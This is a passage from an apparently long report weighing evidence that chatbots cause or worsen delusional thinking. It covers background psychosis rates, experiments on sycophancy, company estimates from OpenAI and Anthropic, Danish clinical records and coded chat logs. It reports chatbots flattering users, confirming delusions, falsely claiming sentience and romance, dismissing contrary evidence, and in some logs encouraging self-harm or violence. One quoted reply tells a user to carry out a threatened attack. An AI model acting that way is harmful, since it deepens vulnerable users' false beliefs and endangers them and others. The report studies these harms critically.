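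A similar fear led Japan's government to stop recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The government had added the vaccine to its national programme in April 2013. By then, girls and their families were already reporting chronic pain, convulsions and difficulty walking, and had formed a victims' group. The government withdrew its recommendation that June, although girls could still have the vaccine free. Uptake then fell from about 70% to less than 1%.

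The victims' group asked the city of Nagoya to investigate, and the city sent a questionnaire about 24 symptoms to roughly 71,000 young women. Sadao Suzuki and Akihiro Hosono analysed nearly 30,000 replies in *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms in Japanese young women* (2018). None of the 24 symptoms was significantly more common among vaccinated women, though these women were somewhat more likely to have seen a doctor about a few of the symptoms, such as heavy menstrual bleeding. More than half the women did not reply, so the survey could have missed a very rare reaction. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the widespread injury that campaigners described.

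Japan did not resume its recommendation of the HPV vaccine until April 2022. *Impact of HPV vaccine hesitancy on cervical cancer in Japan* (2020), by Kate Simms and colleagues, estimated that the collapse in vaccination from 2013 to 2019 would eventually cause 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths. The girls' pain was real and deserved treatment, but the government treated a signal as proof that the vaccine was the cause, and kept the recommendation suspended for years after better evidence was available.

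### Silicone breast implants

Women with silicone breast implants began reporting joint pain, exhaustion and connective tissue diseases in the 1980s. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants because their makers had not shown them to be safe. Thousands of women sued, and Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

By then Sherine Gabriel and colleagues had published *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders after Breast Implantation* (1994). They compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 women of similar age who did not. Five women with implants developed a connective-tissue disease, as did ten without, almost exactly the same rate. Larger studies followed, and in 1999 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that there was no convincing evidence that the implants caused such diseases. The FDA allowed the implants back on general sale in 2006.

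In 1997 a case report described anaplastic large-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system, next to a breast implant. More cases appeared, and in 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link. Mintsje de Boer and colleagues examined Dutch records in *Breast Implants and the Risk of Anaplastic Large-Cell Lymphoma in the Breast* (2018). Of 43 women who had this lymphoma in the breast, 32 had an implant on that side, compared with one of 146 women who had other lymphomas of the breast.

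A woman with implants had about a 1 in 12,000 risk of developing the lymphoma by age 70, so a study of 749 women had practically no chance of finding it. Most cases involved implants with a rough, textured surface, and the manufacturer Allergan withdrew its textured implants worldwide in 2019.

The lymphoma does not show that the earlier claims were right, because it is a different disease and doctors discovered it by a different route. But the studies of the 1990s did not prove that the implants were safe either. They covered the harms that women were reporting at the time, and provided little evidence about the lymphoma, which hardly anybody had yet noticed.

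### A hope that patients disproved

Patients can also test a belief themselves. In 2008 a small Italian study reported that lithium greatly slowed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. None of the 16 patients who took lithium died within 15 months, compared with about 29% of the 28 who did not. Many people with ALS could not wait for a larger trial and persuaded their doctors to prescribe it.

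Some patients taking lithium recorded their doses and symptoms on PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with serious illnesses track their condition. Paul Wicks and colleagues at the company analysed these records in *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online and a patient-matching algorithm* (2011). They matched 149 patients who took lithium with 447 who did not, choosing people whose disease had been progressing at a similar pace beforehand. After 12 months, lithium had made no difference to the disease's progression. Randomised trials later reached the same conclusion.

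These patients badly wanted lithium to work, but their own records showed that it didn't. The method depended on scores from before the patients took the drug, and on other members of the website who had the same disease but never took it. Groups of harmed users usually lack both. The Human Line Project has neither, because people come to it only after a crisis.

### How many psychoses would occur anyway

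Some ChatGPT users will develop psychosis for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 have a first episode each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the ordinary rate, the expected number of first episodes among that many people is:

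800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 213,000 a year

The 95% confidence interval for the rate, 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of 176,000 to 254,000. Even the middle figure is rough, because 79% of the studies in the review came from Europe, rates varied greatly between places, and ChatGPT's users differ from the people in those studies. The users are probably younger, for example, and psychosis tends to begin in young adulthood.

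This is about 580 people a day, or nearly 50 every two hours, which is as many crises as Hill and Valentino-DeVries found in total. Even if only 1 in 100 users talked to a chatbot all night, and they had the ordinary risk, about 2,100 of them would have a first episode each year. The Human Line Project's coded forms contain 102 reports of delusions.

Counting cases therefore can't establish whether chatbots cause psychosis, even if the count reaches the thousands. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 5%, more than 10,000 extra people would become ill each year, but the increase would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the background rate. Unlike the lymphoma found next to breast implants, psychosis is common enough that a large number of extra cases could go unnoticed.

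### Becoming ill and chatting more

A sceptic can also explain why so many of these people used a chatbot heavily by treating heavy use as an early symptom of the illness. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a great deal and starts grand projects. Someone becoming paranoid may stop confiding in friends. Both might turn to a chatbot, which is available all night and keeps replying. On this account, the family notice the chatbot use before they notice the illness, and mistake it for the cause.

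People with undiagnosed stomach cancer may take heartburn pills for its first symptoms, and the pills then look as though they cause cancer. Drug researchers call this protopathic bias.

Even with hospital records, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused the harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched psychiatric notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for mentions of AI. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their symptoms. Raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and had set off new symptoms in 3 previously healthy people. In 6 others, AI had become the focus of the delusions.

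For 17 of the 28, this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But the pattern would be much the same if the beginning of an illness drives people to chatbots. The raters also relied on doctors' notes, and doctors may ask more about recent habits when a patient is psychotic for the first time.

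The sceptic's account fits some cases badly. Allan Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he began to give up his belief when Gemini's responses cast doubt on his theory. Delusions often persist when contradicted, so his recovery makes the belief seem more like an error produced by his conversations with ChatGPT than the start of an independent illness.

### A patient and her chat log

Psychiatrists have examined a few cases much more closely. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old medical professional, whom they call Ms. A in *You're Not Crazy*. She had never had psychosis or mania, though she took an antidepressant and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

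Ms. A began using GPT-4o after about 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked the chatbot whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" him. It warned her that it could not replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to him.

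She recovered with antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became delusional again.

The stimulant, the lack of sleep and the end of treatment could each explain Ms. A's relapse, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a drug reaction that returns when the patient restarts the drug. She was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions came back largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental.

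They still conclude from the log that the chatbot clearly helped to form her first delusions. That seems right as an account of how her beliefs formed. It is less clear that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT, because two sleepless nights on a stimulant are dangerous for some people whether or not they are talking to a chatbot. Her case is good evidence that a chatbot can shape and strengthen a delusion, but weak evidence that a chatbot alone can cause psychosis.

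### Who influences whom

If the chatbot only repeats what a deluded user tells it, its replies should not help to predict what the user writes next. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions, many of them members of the Human Line Project. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a delusional message depends on what came before. For the user's messages, it has this form:

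log-odds of a delusional message = user's baseline + influence of the user's earlier delusional messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets separate influences add up. Each delusional message has an influence that fades over time. The influence of a chatbot's message on the user halves in about 0.8 of a user's turn, but new messages often arrive before the old influence has gone, so it can build up.

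Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without the chatbot's influence on the user. It predicted the messages much less well, by more than chance could explain. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages added 0.38 to the log-odds of a delusional message, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. The user's own earlier messages had almost the same effect. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would also endorse a delusion. Users tended to trigger sudden rises in delusional messages, and the chatbot kept the delusion going.

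Economists call this predictive relationship Granger causality, and it is weaker than causation. A label of "delusional" or "not delusional" doesn't record how severe a user's delusion is. If a user sounds agitated in a way the label doesn't capture, the chatbot may match that tone, and its reply will then predict the user's next message without having influenced it. The language model also read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so a delusional reply could have made it more likely to label the user's answer delusional. All 19 people had become delusional, so we can't tell from their logs how often a chatbot makes a healthy user delusional.

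The study therefore counts against the idea that the chatbot only echoed the user, but it can't rule out that an illness drove both sides of the conversation. An earlier paper, *Technological folie à deux* (2025), found the same two-way pattern in 300 simulated conversations in which a program also played the user. Such a simulation can show that the pattern is possible, but not how often it happens to people.

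### Experiments on agreement

Researchers can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional, but they can test whether a flattering chatbot changes ordinary judgements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them got a chatbot that took their side, and the rest got one that did not.

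Participants who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and believing that the reply came from an AI did not reduce them. People rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more.

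Random assignment deals with reverse causation, because participants did not choose their chatbot. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the comparison chatbot making people doubt themselves. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) helps with this problem because it compared two chatbots with a control group. The standard chatbot did not strengthen people's initial leanings, and weakened them in one group. A more sycophantic version strengthened them.

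A chatbot can also mislead someone without flattery, by choosing evidence that fits what they already believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another example. If someone guesses "each number goes up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, the guess seems to have passed a test, but the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess. A perfectly logical person who treats such examples as independent evidence will grow more certain without getting closer to the truth.

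Of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which examples to choose, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples. The standard chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one that researchers had told to confirm users' guesses. More people dropped out of the group with random examples, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, this suggests how an intelligent man could spend three weeks getting a chatbot to confirm worthless mathematics. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Perfectly rational simulated users became firmly convinced of something false more often as the chatbot grew more sycophantic, and almost never did with an impartial one.

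Psychiatrists have proposed a fuller mechanism, an "amplification spiral" in which the chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, tailors its replies to the user and avoids disagreement (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*). Each of these is measurable, so researchers could vary them one at a time.

The experiments involved quarrels and number puzzles, which are far less serious than illness that puts people in a psychiatric ward. But they do show that agreement from a chatbot changes what healthy people believe, which is the step a sceptic might most reasonably have doubted. Together with the logs, the experiments make it likely that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions. Chatbots probably also led a few people, such as Brooks, into false beliefs they would not otherwise have held. We still don't know whether chatbots cause psychotic illness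 in people who would have stayed well.

### What study would settle it

Au Yeung and colleagues call for case registries and long-term studies of affected people. A registry would give better descriptions than an online form, but if it included only people who became ill, it would share the Human Line Project's main weakness. A more useful study would recruit everyone admitted to certain hospitals with a first episode of psychosis, along with similar people who had not become psychotic, and ask both groups for their chat logs. Investigators could then check whether heavy use began before the first signs of illness, such as lost sleep or odd messages to friends. Even so, people who use chatbots heavily may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

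Letting chance decide which chatbot people use avoids this problem. Companies already do this in A/B tests. When OpenAI tested its flattering update in April 2025, becoming ill did not affect which version a user received. If the company still has the records, independent researchers could check the messages that users in each group wrote over the following weeks for signs of delusion, and compare the groups. The researchers should not know which version each person had used, and they should leave out the chatbot's replies, which would reveal it. Affected communities could tell them what signs to look for, such as a sudden world-changing discovery or a mission that the user must keep secret.

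To test for psychotic illness itself, the researchers would need medical records and a very large trial. With a million users in each group for two weeks, each group would have only about 10 first episodes at the background rate, too few to detect anything but a huge effect. With 10 million in each group for three months, each would have about 665. If one version raised the risk by 20%, its group would have about 798 instead, a difference too large to put down to chance.

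A company could run such a trial ethically by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first, so that nobody received a worse product than the one already on sale. Linking the results to medical records would require users' consent and strict privacy protection. Individual families still would not learn whether the chatbot caused their relative's psychosis. If the risk rose by 20%, about one in six of the psychoses in the higher-risk group would be due to the chatbot, but the trial could not identify which ones.

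## How often it happens: community reports beside companies' own records

Even if a trial proved that chatbots make some people ill, a support group's reports could not show how many. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an *Observer* investigation, reports that the Human Line Project had collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies by April 2026. The risk cannot be estimated by dividing these cases by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, which would give about one in two million. The 376 people had used several companies' chatbots over more than a year, and nobody knows how many others went through the same thing and never heard of the group.

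Companies do have the denominator needed to calculate rates, because they know how many people used a chatbot in a given week. They also know which version each person had and what everyone wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their users' conversations for signs of trouble and published rates. Danish researchers have searched psychiatric records.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For 800 million weekly users, this gives:

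psychosis or mania: 800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

suicidal planning or intent: 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

Another category, heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, also came to about 0.15%. One person can fall into several categories, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

These figures estimate how many people wrote something worrying. They don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill or how it replied. If a woman mentions voices she has heard for ten years and ChatGPT urges her to call her doctor, she could be counted in the same way as a man whom ChatGPT has just declared a prophet. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the figures haven't been externally validated and don't separate AI-associated delusions from psychosis in general.

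The 560,000 is also not comparable to the 213,000 first episodes of psychosis that the ordinary rate predicts among that many people in a year. The yearly number covers only people who fall ill for the first time. OpenAI's weekly number can also include mania, long-standing illness and false alarms, and many of the same people may be counted again the following week.

False alarms could make up most of the total. OpenAI accepts some of them to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Two measures describe how well a detection system works. Precision is the share of flagged users who are in trouble, and recall is the share of users in trouble whom the system flags.

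Suppose that 80,000 of the 800 million users, or 1 in 10,000, are in a psychotic or manic crisis in a given week. A system with 90% recall would flag 72,000 of them. If it also wrongly flagged just 0.06% of everyone else, that would add about 480,000 people, for a total of 552,000, or 0.07% of users. Precision would be only 13%, and the true number would be about a seventh of the published one. In general:

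people in trouble = people flagged × precision / recall

In this example, 552,000 × 0.13 / 0.90 is about 80,000. OpenAI did not report precision or recall with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected for them. The true number could also be higher than 560,000 if the system misses many people. Allan Brooks, for example, wrote mostly about mathematics, which may not look like an emergency. OpenAI classes an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis or mania, and it is unclear whether the 0.07% includes such delusions.

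OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, compared with the GPT-5 of August 2025. The company did not publish the starting rate for ordinary use, so this could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. It also did not publish a matching estimate for spring 2025, when families began to raise the alarm, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of people in trouble has since risen or fallen.

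The company has since said its estimates may change significantly as it learns more. Au Yeung and colleagues were still citing them in August 2026. Two months later, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Anthropic's study examined exchanges between users and the chatbot, whereas OpenAI's estimates concerned users' state of mind. The study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research.

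The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

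For beliefs about reality, Claude might fail to correct a mistaken statistic in a mild case or validate a questionable belief in a moderate one. In a severe case, it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. A summary by Anthropic gives approximate rates.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
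| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rate for beliefs is 0.076%, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Many of these would not involve delusions, because a conversation also counted as severe if Claude agreed without any caveat that a user with vague symptoms had a rare disease.

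Some of the conversations closely resemble the accounts support groups have collected. Claude told people who believed in a coordinated plot against them that their evidence was "CONFIRMED" or a "SMOKING GUN", and assured others that they were prophets or divine beings. It more often endorsed users' existing beliefs than invented new ones. People didn't have to find a support group or blame a chatbot to be included in this sample, so the study is good evidence that the pattern occurs beyond the people who complain and in a different company's product.

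The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of them still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably minimums, because a person who regrets a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

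The ratings are fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and "moderate" would count as a match for "severe". The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. A companion app whose chatbot behaved exactly like Claude could therefore have a far higher overall rate.

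A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. If every user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly, about 0.76% of users would have at least one each week. If a few people had all the severe ones, the share could be as low as 0.076%.

### Danish psychiatric records

Hospital records describe people a clinician has examined. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes ran from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request.

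Of 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, covering 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of these cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6, and eating disorders in 5. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

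The 38 patients are 0.07% of the psychiatric patients whose records the researchers searched over a period of almost three years. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but of ChatGPT users in one week. Anthropic's figure for severe distortion of beliefs is 0.076% of conversations with Claude. The three figures are similar by coincidence, since they are shares of different things.

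The Danish researchers warn against treating their result as a rate, because doctors had not systematically asked patients about chatbots. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". Notes about chatbots became more common over time, which he thinks is partly because staff became more aware of the technology. The researchers also say the study doesn't establish a causal link.

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, argues that data from health providers are probably the best way to get representative evidence of harm across patients, but this depends on clinicians asking every patient about chatbot use. The *Observer* describes a case in which they didn't. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, stopped sleeping in spring 2025 after weeks of conversation with xAI's chatbot, Grok. His family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home. After police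 and doctors had him detained in a psychiatric hospital, staff let him keep his devices, and he went on messaging Grok. His doctors now believe that his chatbot use led to the psychosis, but it took months for anyone to make the connection, so a search of his early notes for "chatbot" might have found nothing.

Clinical records also leave out anyone who never reaches a clinic. Shah and Morrin say that only long-term studies of whole populations can establish how common these harms are.

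### Could company records replace community reports?

The case for relying on company records instead of volunteers is strong. A company can search every conversation on its service, including those of people who are too ashamed to report, still deluded or dead. It doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory, and it can look for a problem the day after releasing a new version instead of waiting months for families to find each other. It can also find things that no relative knows. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her parents, therapist or best friend. Her mother had noticed her poor sleep and anxiety but thought they came from looking for a job.

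OpenAI has used AI models to review millions of conversations for faults in ChatGPT's behaviour, and the models found some that users seemed not to have noticed. If these methods work as well as they might, a support group with 376 cases seems a slow and biased way to learn what the company could already know.

This argument is right about coverage and speed, but a search can only find what someone has decided to look for. OpenAI's records contained Brooks's conversation in May 2025, but its investigators were not searching for distress at the time. The company did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. By then, outsiders' accounts had given it good reason to do so.

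Outsiders also cannot check how a company defines its categories. The *Observer* spoke to a member of OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing and reported that council members did not know how the company had made its estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI has not disclosed its methods for detecting delusions. A community group may define its categories loosely, but researchers at King's College London could read the Human Line Project's forms and publish how often they disagreed.

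Company records stop when the user closes the app, so they don't show whether a user who suddenly falls silent has recovered or is in hospital. Anthropic's study could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. The company also keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so to look back over a year the researchers had to use more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate. Moderate and severe cases became more common in that sample, especially from about June 2025, but the sample was self-selected, as community reports are, and the people giving ratings may have changed.

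Those ratings are a poor guide to harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave one less often than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed regret.

### What happens after a flag

A company can also detect a dangerous conversation and do nothing useful about it. Adler later ran OpenAI's own safety tools on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and the tools flagged many of them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a further step for teenagers, in which its system and trained reviewers look for possible signs of serious self-harm and may notify parents.

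The Pulitzer Center's investigation *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group has the job of going through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. This is plausible, since spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. Software has to be used to select which conversations a person sees, and a user ranked too low may be counted in the company's statistics without anyone having read their messages.

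Outside tests suggest that the alerts often fail too. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that assesses technology for children, tried 450 prompts on teenage safety and triggered only two alerts to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. These figures give a failure rate only if every prompt deserved an alert. Alerting parents too readily would also discourage teenagers from being honest.

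Reporting a problem directly may not help either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content, including fictional suicide notes that ChatGPT had written for a supposed 13-year-old. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that OpenAI replied once and did not address the content. This was one group's small test, but Brooks had much the same experience with a real crisis.

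### Using the sources together

Community reports could make the company's rates more trustworthy. Suppose 100 members of a support group consented to let OpenAI check their accounts for the weeks when they were in crisis. If its system had flagged 60 of them at the time, its recall for such people would be about 60%. Recall among all users might be lower, because members' crises tend to be severe and so may be easier to detect. Independent clinicians could estimate precision by reading a random sample of flagged conversations, with names removed. With both numbers, one could reasonably estimate from OpenAI's count of flagged users how many people were in trouble, though not how many ChatGPT had harmed.

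Some of the evidence for such a check already exists. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 users, and journalists had confirmed real-life events described in some of those logs. A company searching its own records would have the conversations but not the confirmation that the events happened.

Tests before release can't show how often these harms happen, because their designers choose hard cases on purpose. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated scoring rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies as satisfactory, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the remaining 8% is not an estimate of how many distressed users get a bad reply.

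| Source | What it shows best | What it tends to miss | Can it give a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community reports | Unfamiliar harms, and what happened to the user's health, work and family | People who stay silent, still believe the chatbot or have never heard of the group | No |
| Company records | The exact conversation, the version, and how many people used it | Life outside the chat, and harms nobody has thought to search for | Yes, for worrying conversations, if outsiders can check the errors |
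| Clinical records | Diagnosis, treatment and other possible causes | People who never reach a clinic, and chatbot use that nobody asked about | Yes, for patients, if clinicians ask all of them |
| Pre-release tests | How different versions handle the same difficult conversation | How often such conversations occur, and what the user does next | No |

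## Chat logs and the tests built from them

Someone who has recovered from a delusional spiral can say what the chatbot did to them, but rarely remembers its exact words or what they typed just before. A chat log contains both, and if the user exported it from ChatGPT as a data file, it also shows the time of each message and which model answered.

The exact text of a chat log can be evidence for or against the chatbot. In one log that Moore and colleagues studied, a user who had come to believe in AI sentience showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted the belief, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence. In another, the user asked the chatbot to disregard reality. Months later, the first user might have forgotten having doubts, and the second might not want to mention the request.

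Logs have gaps too. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for a different answer. Researchers have to pick one branch to read the tree as a single conversation, and lose some of the answers the user replaced. A log may cover only one of several chatbots a person used. It can also be hard to tell from the text alone whether a user who claims magical powers believes the claim or is writing a story.

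Interviews can fill some of these gaps. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about how their spirals developed. Moore and colleagues say that many of their participants also gave interviews, and that their accounts matched their logs. This suggests that these few people were honest, though some may have reread their conversations first.

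### Nineteen people's conversations

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran a survey that invited people to describe a harmful experience and upload their chat logs. Journalists referred some of the participants. The Human Line Project gave the researchers other logs with the users' consent, after removing identifying details.

The researchers kept 19 logs after excluding files they could not process, conversations in other languages, and logs with no sign of delusions. Delusions appear in all 19 logs because the researchers selected for them, so their presence is not a finding.

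The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person's log has 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while the shortest has 125. The researchers calculated most rates separately for each person and then averaged them, so that the longest logs would not dominate the results. The files do not record which model was used for nearly half the participants. Where they do, 81% of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

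The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, or labels for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. They later cut these to 28, which include flattery, claims of sentience, romantic interest, suicidal thoughts and encouragement of violence. There were nearly 400,000 messages, too many to code by hand, so the team used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message together with the three before it and rated from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. A rating of 7 was enough for most codes, but those about harm needed a 9.

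To check the model's work, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that the model had marked and ten chosen at random. Three of them judged each message without seeing the model's answer. The model's agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.566, close to the humans' agreement with one another (0.613).

The model tended to apply the codes too often, which these averages do not show. Among the 280 messages picked at random, the model found a match in 49 and the human majority in 25. Some of the published rates are therefore probably too high, but the problem varies greatly from code to code. The model and the humans agreed in 19 of 20 messages on whether a chatbot had claimed to be sentient. The model marked 13 of 20 messages as giving the user or their ideas grand significance, and the humans confirmed four.

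### What the chatbots wrote

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were coded as sycophantic, but the category includes encouraging users and summarising what they have just said, which good teachers also do. The study had no logs from unharmed users, so the figure can't show that these conversations were more sycophantic than ordinary ones.

The chatbots' claims of sentience are stronger evidence. On average, 21.2% of a chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness, and such messages appeared at least five times in 18 of the 19 logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

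Moore and colleagues also examined which messages came before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(messages remaining) = baseline + effect of the code + effect of how far the conversation has gone

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Chatbots' declarations of love may keep people talking, but someone already absorbed in a romance with a chatbot will also have longer conversations and receive more declarations. The analysis can't separate these two explanations.

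Two researchers checked every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or assisted self-harm.

The paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 33.3% in a chart and 17% in the text. The chart's figure is the estimated chance that at least one of the three messages after a violent one encouraged or assisted violence. To steady estimates based on few cases, the researchers added the equivalent of two imaginary cases at the usual rate:

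estimate = (cases followed by encouragement + 2 × usual rate) / (82 + 2)

The usual rate is close to zero, so 33.3% corresponds to 28 of the 82 messages. The same method gives 16.7% for replies that discouraged violence, which corresponds to 14 messages, or 17% of the 82. The sentence in the text therefore almost certainly reports the discouragement figure as the encouragement figure. An online summary by Moore and colleagues uses only 33.3%.

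Even the correct figure is unreliable. The humans checked ten messages that the model had marked as assisting violence and confirmed only three. Only two of the 19 users had more than four confirmed violent messages, so the result mostly reflects how chatbots answered two people. It doesn't show that chatbots encourage a third of violent users. Some of the replies were still alarming. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company, which he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then, if he still wanted to burn them, "do it with her beside you."

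### Replaying the conversations with other models

Researchers can also use old logs to examine newer models. In a replay test, they give a model the opening of a real past conversation and score how the model continues it.

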